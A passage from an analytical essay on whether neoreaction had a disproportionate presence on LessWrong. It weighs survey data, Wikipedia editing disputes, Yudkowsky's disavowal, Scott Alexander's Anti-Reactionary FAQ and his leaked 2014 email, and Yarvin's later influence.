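Sandifer's word "disproportionate" is still accurate, because two per cent of American adults would be about five million people, and neoreaction never had a following close to that size. The last column of the table shows that, until 2016, people who took a reactionary label outnumbered those who called themselves conservative, which must be rare outside the movement's own blogs. This is partly because people had to choose between the two labels. In 2014 the simpler question had no neoreactionary option, and 67 people chose conservative.

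The share didn't grow between 2012 and 2016, while neoreaction was becoming better known. It probably would have grown if LessWrong had been converting many of its readers. This is only weak evidence against conversion, because converts may have left for places like More Right, and because "reactionary" covers more people than "neoreactionary" does.

These surveys also counted only people who chose to answer. The person who wrote up the 2012 results doubted that they represented the community, and knew people who had built their lives around it but had never taken the survey. Only about 600 of that year's respondents had ever commented, while a separate count found 1,390 people who had written at least ten comments. Neoreactionaries might have avoided the survey, or they might have been especially keen to take it. Joke answers also matter when the numbers are this small, as in 2012, when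 three people called themselves fascists and a fourth was willing to only if he could be the leader.

A head count is also a poor measure of how much each group posted. More than a third of the 2014 respondents only read the site, and 309 had ever posted anything longer than a comment. If all 29 neoreactionaries had been among those 309, they would have made up 9 per cent of the people who started discussions. That is an upper limit, and the true share was probably much lower, but it shows how 2 per cent of the readers might look like a "significant chunk" to someone following the arguments every day.

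### Agreeing with an idea without taking the label

The strongest survey evidence for Sandifer comes from a different question. In 2014 respondents rated "human biodiversity", the label used in these circles for claims of inborn differences between races, from 1 (bad) to 5 (great). The mean of 1,321 answers was 2.93, just under the midpoint and up from 2.7 the year before. But *2014 Survey Results* puts the upper quartile at 4, so at least a quarter of those who answered, about 330 people, rated the idea 4 or 5. That is more than eleven times the number who called themselves neoreactionary.

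This is much closer to her claim about a larger group that was willing to listen. Some respondents may have chosen 3 because they didn't know the phrase, or may have taken it to mean only that people vary. But it is hard to explain a quarter of the answers this way, particularly because respondents who approved of human biodiversity also tended to disapprove of feminism (a correlation of −0.36) and immigration (−0.26).

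People can believe in inborn racial differences without wanting to abolish elections. The same respondents rated immigration 4 and feminism 3.67 on average, and 59 per cent of them had voted. A large minority of those surveyed were open to one of the far right's central beliefs, though most people on the site rejected the far right's politics. That minority of 330 far outnumbered the 29 neoreactionaries, but calling all of them neoreactionaries would badly misrepresent what they wanted.

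### How half a movement can be 1 per cent of a site

In 2013 a LessWrong commenter gave an example that explains much of the quarrel. In a hypothetical society of 10 neoreactionaries and 10,000 liberals, 5 of the neoreactionaries and 500 of the liberals read LessWrong. Half of all neoreactionaries read the site, so they think of it as one of theirs, but they make up only about 1 per cent of its readers (5 of 505), so the other readers hardly notice them.

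Sandifer and the rationalists are describing the same five people. Sandifer was writing a book about neoreaction, and anyone who starts by studying that movement will often come across LessWrong, whereas rationalists start from LessWrong and seldom come across the movement. A neoreactionary in the example is also ten times as likely as a liberal to read the site, which is what "disproportionate" means.

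Another commenter objected that this explains only what neoreactionaries think, because liberals had also called LessWrong a neoreactionary site and should have seen the same 1 per cent as everyone else. That objection holds only if they came across LessWrong in the ordinary way. The discussion had begun with someone who first saw LessWrong as a point on a neoreactionary blog's map of neoreactionary websites. Outsiders who discover a forum through a movement's own maps, or through a book about the movement, pick up the movement's view of it.

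Nobody knows how many neoreactionaries there were, so the survey can't show what share of them used LessWrong. If there were 300 in 2014, the 29 in the survey were about a tenth of them. If there were 3,000, the 29 were about 1 per cent, and LessWrong was a minor gathering place for them.

Nor does the example show whether the five picked up their politics on LessWrong or brought it with them.

### David Gerard and the Wikipedia article

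RationalWiki, Wikipedia, Sandifer's book and a review of that book all connect LessWrong with neoreaction. The four sources are not independent, because Gerard edited the book and contributed to the RationalWiki and Wikipedia coverage.

TracingWoodgrains sets out the case against Gerard. He joined LessWrong in October 2010 and wrote more than 3,000 comments, mostly friendly ones, before he soured on the site. From early 2013 he revised RationalWiki's article on Roko's basilisk hundreds of times, and from early 2014 he worked on its article about neoreaction. He and Sandifer were friends from their years as Wikipedia editors. She thanks him in the book for pointing her to sources, and cites the basilisk article.

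Shortly after publicising Sandifer's Kickstarter, Gerard stopped another editor from removing a mention of neoreaction from Wikipedia's article on LessWrong. When somebody objected that neoreaction wasn't popular on the site, he added a survey that put it below 2 per cent. He then also cited Adam Riggio's review of Sandifer's book. Over the next few years he gave neoreaction its own section and removed the survey. In 2019 an editor deleted the section, complaining that its sources had all drawn on earlier versions of the Wikipedia page or on RationalWiki. Gerard called that editor a conspiracy theorist, and the section stayed.

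Gerard declined to answer TracingWoodgrains's questions, saying he couldn't see it as a productive use of his time, but his defence is clear from what he wrote over the years. Wikipedia goes by what published sources say, so he kept asking what the reliable ones said. In 2017 he told LessWrong's users that if those sources led back to him, it was because he was an expert on the subject. He also denied being as partisan as his opponents, because he didn't think declining to promote a fringe movement was equivalent to promoting one. It is also in his favour that he knew LessWrong from the inside, almost always used his own name, and announced his work on the book publicly, and that RationalWiki preserved the basilisk story during LessWrong's ban.

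Gerard's critics are right about Riggio's review. Gerard edited the book under review, so the review was not an independent source for him to cite in an encyclopedia. Removing the survey figure also left readers with no idea of scale. The critics' case against his other citations is weaker. Gerard also cited Breitbart, which had claimed that neoreaction grew out of comments on LessWrong, and the German newspaper FAZ. TracingWoodgrains suspects that both had relied on Gerard's articles, but that is a guess, and FAZ's editors could no longer reconstruct where their claim came from. The Breitbart claim is wrong in any case, since Yarvin's blog is older than LessWrong.

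Much of the evidence doesn't depend on Gerard, including the survey answers, Hanson's posts and Anissimov's account of himself. Even TracingWoodgrains accepts as "reasonable and accurate" a TechCrunch remark that neoreactionaries occasionally cropped up on LessWrong. The claim about a "significant chunk" of vocal members relies most on people like Gerard, because it is based on memories, and Sandifer doesn't say whose.

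Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, writes that the rationalist community "incubated" race science and "an affection for autocracy", and thinks this matters more now that its alumni work in AI companies and safety institutes. He says numerous sources document his account, but for neoreaction the number of sources matters less than how many had first-hand knowledge. "Incubated" also implies that the ideas grew there, but the neoreactionary share of LessWrong's survey respondents didn't grow between 2012 and 2016.

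## The rationalists' rejection of neoreaction and Sandifer's answer

Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander had both publicly rejected neoreaction well before Sandifer announced her book. Yudkowsky was responding to the journalist Finley (2013), who wrote in the TechCrunch article *Geeks for Monarchy* that readers might have seen neoreactionaries "crop-up" on LessWrong, and noted that Anissimov had been media director of Yudkowsky's institute. But Finley denied that he was describing a conspiracy, and he expected neoreaction never to get beyond "a tiny cult following".

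### Yudkowsky's disavowal

By then, an old LessWrong thread asking why Yarvin was so popular there had reached the first page of Google's results for his pen name. Yudkowsky put a note at the top: "The answer is that he's not popular here." He cited the 2012 survey, in which 2.5 per cent of respondents had called themselves reactionary. If that was a higher share than in the general population, he thought it was because Yarvin had commented on Overcoming Bias and brought some of his own readers with him. In Sandifer's account, by contrast, Yarvin found his first readers on Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky also recommended Alexander's Anti-Reactionary FAQ.

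The note is mostly about numbers, and Yudkowsky was right about those. But he was unfair to Finley. He accused Finley of pretending that Yarvin was popular on LessWrong, when Finley had said only that neoreactionaries turned up there. Yudkowsky also couldn't remember anyone else discussing Yarvin on the site in the past year or so. But neoreactionaries were defending monarchy in a LessWrong discussion, *Open Thread, November 23-30, 2013*, the week Finley's article came out.

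RationalWiki, which has little reason to flatter Yudkowsky, says in *Neoreactionary movement* that he explicitly repudiated neoreaction, and cites this thread. It adds that he has kept saying he wants nothing to do with neoreactionaries, and cites an April 2016 Tumblr post of his. In its account, the neoreactionaries took offence and left, many for the comments section of Alexander's blog.

Yarvin was hostile to the rationalists in turn. In a passage that a user copied into the open thread, he compared LessWrong to Robespierre's Cult of Reason and said that no formula could make anyone wise. Another user, stung by the charge that rationalists were humourless, pointed out that their main recruiting document was a Harry Potter fanfiction.

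### Alexander's case for neoreaction

Alexander's "Reactionary Philosophy in an Enormous, Planet-Sized Nutshell", from earlier in 2013, sets out the neoreactionary case as persuasively as he could. According to Isegoria, a blog with many reactionary readers, the essay passed the ideological Turing test, meaning a reader couldn't tell its author was an opponent.

In the passage that Isegoria reproduced, Alexander describes Western society as having moved left for several centuries, from the divine right of kings through constitutional monarchy to social democracy. In this account, someone who demands that it move left faster gets called a bold iconoclast and becomes a professor, while someone who wants to undo a change from the past two centuries loses their job and friends. The argument is that a society that really welcomed dissent would treat the two alike.

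His examples of undoing a change are ending women's right to vote and bringing back segregation or slavery. People have good reason to be angrier about these than about most radical proposals, because these would take away other people's freedom. Whether history shows a steady drift also depends on the starting date. One of Isegoria's commenters went back to 2000 BC and found Western government swinging between despotism and republican oligarchy.

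### How the FAQ argues

Alexander came to worry that he had done "too good a job of steelmanning", or putting an opponent's case in its best form. He had left out beliefs that neoreactionaries actually held but that struck him as foolish. In October 2013 he rebutted those beliefs in *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ*, a very long series of questions and answers on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He mainly targeted Anissimov's claims about history and traditional monarchy and Yarvin's plan to run the state as a company.

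Part of the FAQ disputes how neoreactionaries classify governments. Yarvin and Anissimov say that "demotist" governments, those that claim to rule in the people's name, kill more of their subjects than kings do. The category includes Stalin's Russia, Nazi Germany and modern Britain. Alexander replies that you could prove that mice are bigger than grizzly bears in the same way, by inventing a word for grey animals with large ears, which covers both mice and elephants, and then pointing to the elephants. He thinks the comparison should use the record of liberal democracies, because that is the kind of government neoreaction's opponents want.

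Most of the FAQ is about statistics. Anissimov had written that modern society was in severe decline, and listed crime, suicide, debt and unhappiness among the signs. Neoreactionaries blame this decline on progressive ideas that have been spreading through the West since at least the French Revolution, so Alexander asked for long-term trends that appeared in several countries.

The suicide rate fails this test. Anissimov had cited a rise in the American rate between 1999 and 2010. Alexander answers that the rate fell by about 20 per cent between 1960 and 2002, while feminism and the civil rights movement were changing the country, and that Britain's rate peaked in 1905. He blames the later American rise on the recession, but that is only a partial explanation, because the rise began years before the 2008 crash.

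Claims about crime are harder to settle. Yarvin liked to quote a Victorian author who said that a man could walk anywhere in England at night without a thought of danger. Alexander compares murder rates, because police hear about most murders and the definition changes little. He quotes a history that puts the Victorian homicide rate at generally about 1.5 per 100,000 people a year, and he gives the modern British rate as 1.2. But according to the same history, the rate had fallen to 1 or below by the end of the 1880s, so a neoreactionary who chose 1890 could still say that England used to be safer.

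Better medicine also complicates the comparison. One of Isegoria's commenters cited American research estimating that murder rates would be up to five times higher without the medical advances of the previous forty years. Suppose that British surgeons now save only half of the victims who would have died in 1880. Today's 1.2 murders would then correspond to 2.4 Victorian ones, more than in any year in Alexander's source. However, the Victorian figures are themselves too low, because some killings of infants went undetected. Alexander had anticipated the point about medicine and replied that serious assaults in America had more than halved in twenty years. That is good evidence against a continuous decline, but it doesn't help to compare the present with the Victorian period.

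Alexander concludes that none of the seven trends he examined was getting worse. For instance, he cites a study in which happiness had risen in 19 of the 26 countries with long-term data. His findings are enough to refute Anissimov's list, although the one on crime is less certain than Alexander makes it sound.

### Are kings secure?

The FAQ is more convincing on monarchy. Neoreactionaries argue that a king who can't lose his throne has no need to bribe voters or terrorise his subjects, and can concentrate on governing well. Yarvin's example is Elizabeth I, whose enemies could remove her only by killing her. Alexander points out that this gave them a reason to do so. Her family faced six rebellions in two generations, and only about 30 of 84 Roman emperors died of anything like natural causes.

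Anissimov had praised the stability of Habsburg Austria. Alexander responds that Napoleon conquered it in 1805 and 1809, and that it had eleven simultaneous revolutions in 1848. He adds that it got a new constitution in 1860, became Austria-Hungary in 1867, started a world war in 1914 and ceased to exist in 1918. He then asks readers to think of the American presidency as a dynasty, which by 2013 had passed from one holder to the next 43 times without a violent dispute over the succession.

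He attributes the difference to elections, which give everyone the same simple way to tell who the ruler is. People who hate the ruler can campaign, which is safer than raising an army and more likely to work. A leader who has just won an election is unlikely to face a popular revolt.

Alexander makes democracy's record look cleaner by treating regional secession as a separate problem. That excludes the American Civil War, though the first Southern states seceded because they had lost a presidential election. In January 2021 a mob attacked the US Capitol to stop a transfer of power, which went ahead anyway. Alexander also compares kings with two of the most durable democracies and leaves out elected governments that fell to coups. Even so, long-established democracies have been much better than hereditary monarchies at avoiding wars over who rules.

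Yarvin's company state isn't a hereditary monarchy, so it needs a separate answer. Alexander's example is the Congo under Leopold II of Belgium, who owned it and ran it for profit with overwhelming force. Between two and fifteen million people died. Yarvin's safeguard is competition between small states, and Finley quotes him describing this design as "all 'exit,' no 'voice.'" Leopold's subjects had neither, and Yarvin needs to explain why an absolute ruler who profits from his workers would let them leave.

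### Foseti's objection and Alexander's retreat

Within days, the neoreactionary blogger Foseti complained that the FAQ attacked a view nobody held. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013), he said he had never seen any reactionary argue that everything was getting worse, and that reactionaries instead believe huge improvements in technology have hidden declines in almost everything else. Land went further, arguing that the Cathedral takes the wealth capitalism produces and spends it on purposes that will eventually destroy capitalism.

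Foseti overstated his complaint, since Alexander had quoted Anissimov saying something very close to the view Alexander attacked. But if Foseti's version is what most neoreactionaries believe, graphs of falling poverty don't refute it, because technology could explain them all. A commenter, T. Greer, objected that no evidence could then count against neoreaction, and said the reactionaries he knew had never given him an answer. Comparing countries with the same technology but different governments would test Foseti's version. His claim that progressive politics does the damage would need that comparison, but he doesn't offer one in the quoted passage.

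In March 2014 Alexander added a note to the FAQ saying that he no longer endorsed everything in it. He still thought many of its conclusions were correct, but called the section on decline "weaker than it should be". He also accepted that it was reasonable to complain that he had treated all reactionaries as if they agreed with Anissimov. He did not withdraw the argument about stable government.

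### Sandifer's answer

Sandifer doesn't accept the FAQ as proof that rationalists had dealt with neoreaction. In her May 2016 post on Eruditorum Press, she calls it "ridiculously bogged down in tiny details" and says it has too little big-picture criticism. She thinks the Nutshell essay is much better, which would mean that the rationalists' best-known writer on the subject made a stronger case for neoreaction than against it.

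She is partly right. Much of the FAQ accepts Anissimov's terms, implicitly treating a worse murder rate as an argument for monarchy. A critic who started from what neoreactionaries want to do to women and minorities wouldn't need homicide figures for 1865. But the FAQ's explanation of why elections prevent civil wars is a big-picture argument, and Finley quoted the passage on the stability of democracies that leads up to it. The details were useful too, since RationalWiki relies on the FAQ when it says that neoreactionaries' checkable claims often turn out to be wrong.

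Sandifer later charged that Alexander is a gateway to fascist ideas, which is a claim about his effect on readers. She has also written an essay attacking his prose, and thinks he is more likely a useful idiot for reactionaries than one of them. This is a more modest accusation than that he is secretly a reactionary, and he could have written the FAQ sincerely even if it is true.

*The New York Times* made a similar accusation in February 2021. According to extracts in *The New York Times vs. Slate Star Codex*, a MetaFilter discussion, the newspaper said that Alexander had denounced the neoreactionaries but "also gave them a platform", and that his list of recommended blogs included Land's. It added that in one post he had aligned himself with Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, and that in another he had described Murray's belief that black people are genetically less intelligent.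 Together, the two sentences about Murray suggest that Alexander shares this belief, though the newspaper does not say so in either.

In *A grand anticlimax*, a defence of Alexander, the computer scientist Aaronson complained that the article presented rationalism as a way into extremism and never considered that it could be a way out. It can be either, depending on the reader, and neither Sandifer nor Aaronson has counted how many readers went each way.

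A few neoreactionaries described their conversions in a LessWrong thread, *Neo-reactionaries, why are you neo-reactionary?*. One had become a conservative out of disgust with Democrats in Massachusetts. Another had started thinking about hidden taboos years before reading Yarvin. These accounts suggest that they were already inclined towards neoreaction when they arrived at LessWrong. But another user argued that the site's ideas lead towards neoreaction, because anyone who understands how systems optimise for the wrong thing will soon see democracy as an example. That reasoning may lead a reader to criticise democracy, but it also applies to kings, and Alexander shared most of the site's ideas when he wrote the FAQ.

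### The 2014 email

Better evidence for Sandifer's charge comes from an email that Alexander sent to an acquaintance on 20 February 2014, four months after the FAQ. The recipient published it in 2021, believing that Alexander had not been honest about neoreaction. *The Scott Alexander Email*, by segyges, reproduces it with hostile commentary.

In the email, Alexander defends the time he spends on neoreactionaries by saying they produce "a vast stream of garbage with occasional nuggets of absolute gold". The first nugget on his list is human biodiversity, which he calls "probably partially correct", with a link to a long post about the IQs of black and white Americans. He asks the recipient never to tell anyone he said so. segyges concludes that Alexander believed the difference in scores was probably genetic. This is the natural reading, though "partially" could mean he was claiming something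 weaker.

Alexander also gives his reasons for criticising the movement. Posts about it bring his blog about five times the usual traffic. He likes some of its members and enjoys having them as commenters. He wants them to drop monarchy, feudalism, the Cathedral and traditional gender roles, but keep their criticisms of class and social justice. He also wants to spread the "good parts" of their thought, and expects to do this better as a critic because becoming a reactionary would be "stupid" and lose him readers.

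segyges takes this as an admission that the FAQ was a covert advertisement. The email doesn't go that far. Alexander says his FAQ may have inspired some of the media's interest, which is a remark about its effect, and he asks for the end of the very doctrines it attacks. segyges also finds it suspicious that he credits Anissimov with showing him that crime had risen tenfold in a century, when the FAQ had dismissed Anissimov's crime figures. A simpler explanation is that he had changed his mind. He publicly called that section of the FAQ weak a few weeks later.

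The email is still damaging because it shows that Alexander privately sympathized with one of the far right's central beliefs, hid this from his readers, and hoped to pass on some of what he had learned from neoreactionaries. This supports Sandifer's suspicion about what he was doing, though it can't show how many readers became fascists.

Alexander's defence in the email is that clever opponents force him to think harder, just as reading a creationist shows people how little they know about evolution. This is a good reason to read neoreactionaries, but it doesn't explain the secrecy, which was probably due to fear for his reputation. In a comment that is evidently his, in the LessWrong thread about conversions, he described how he thought such reputations form. Somebody links LessWrong with neoreaction, "even though there are like ten of them here total". People then come to the site to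 discuss neoreaction, which convinces others that the link is real. He suggested moving the subject to his own blog, since he was already "way too tarnished by association with them to ever escape".

### How rationalists received the book

In her roundup of reactions on Eruditorum Press, Sandifer wrote that Yudkowsky's request not to discuss the book was at least consistent with how he dealt with basilisks. Other rationalists ignored the request and wrote about the book at great length. The Tumblr user nostalgebraist wrote a long series of posts that Sandifer calls a mixed review, and it led her to strengthen some passages in the manuscript. Another user, psybersecurity, wrote what she called a "good bad review", meaning that the reviewer understood the book and had sensible reasons for disliking it. A third user parodied her style in ten parts and left out the ninth, as a joke about a chapter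 that Yarvin never wrote.

These descriptions are Sandifer's, and she was promoting the book at the time. But she linked to her critics, and the length of their replies suggests they found something in the book worth arguing with.

Sandifer said the complaint that her book smears rationalists by association came mostly from nydwracu, the blogger active in both circles, and Yudkowsky had raised it too. She answered by clearing Yudkowsky by name. In a comment under that post, nydwracu replied that the book would do as much to spread a false story about Yudkowsky and neoreaction if it contained only pictures of Teletubbies. This is a fair point about the title, because many more people will see it than will read her careful distinctions. But the complaint was odd coming from an admirer of Yarvin, because Yarvin traces modern progressives back to the Puritans and holds that ancestry against them.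 In the same comment, nydwracu asked how many degrees of separation lay between Yale and Hitler.

### How much neoreaction matters

Alexander later came to think that the movement had failed. Ten years on, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, he calls it "stillborn" and describes it as a few hundred very online people. He thinks it hoped to attract young people who were tired of left-wing politics but found ordinary Republicans dull, and that the alt-right attracted them instead. In his account, the alt-right was a handful of white nationalists until 2016, when Hillary Clinton attacked it in a speech that made it sound bigger and more exciting than it was.

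A total that small would make LessWrong's few neoreactionaries a noticeable share of the movement, which helps Sandifer.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out*, Alexander argues that Yarvin betrayed his own best ideas. In his account, the early Yarvin admitted that twentieth-century dictatorships were horrifying and invented safeguards meant to prevent another, while the later Yarvin supports strongmen without the safeguards. Alexander may be right about how Yarvin changed, but he is generous to the early work, which he calls unrealistic but "cool". The safeguards existed only on paper, and the plan always required people to give up their votes first.

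Yarvin's influence has outlasted the movement. The journalist Zack Beauchamp found Yarvin's thought empty but named Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and JD Vance, now vice president, among those Yarvin had influenced. Wikipedia's *Dark Enlightenment* also lists Steve Bannon and the conservative writer Michael Anton among the figures with whom neoreactionary ideas gained support. Alexander was counting followers, but an idea with few followers can still matter if it influences powerful people.

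That influence need not have passed through LessWrong. Finley describes another route, through libertarian projects. Patri Friedman, who founded the Seasteading Institute with Thiel to promote new communities at sea, recommended Yarvin's blog in an essay for the Cato Institute's online magazine. The Seasteading Institute also scheduled Yarvin to speak at its conference in 2009, the year LessWrong opened, but the talk never took place.
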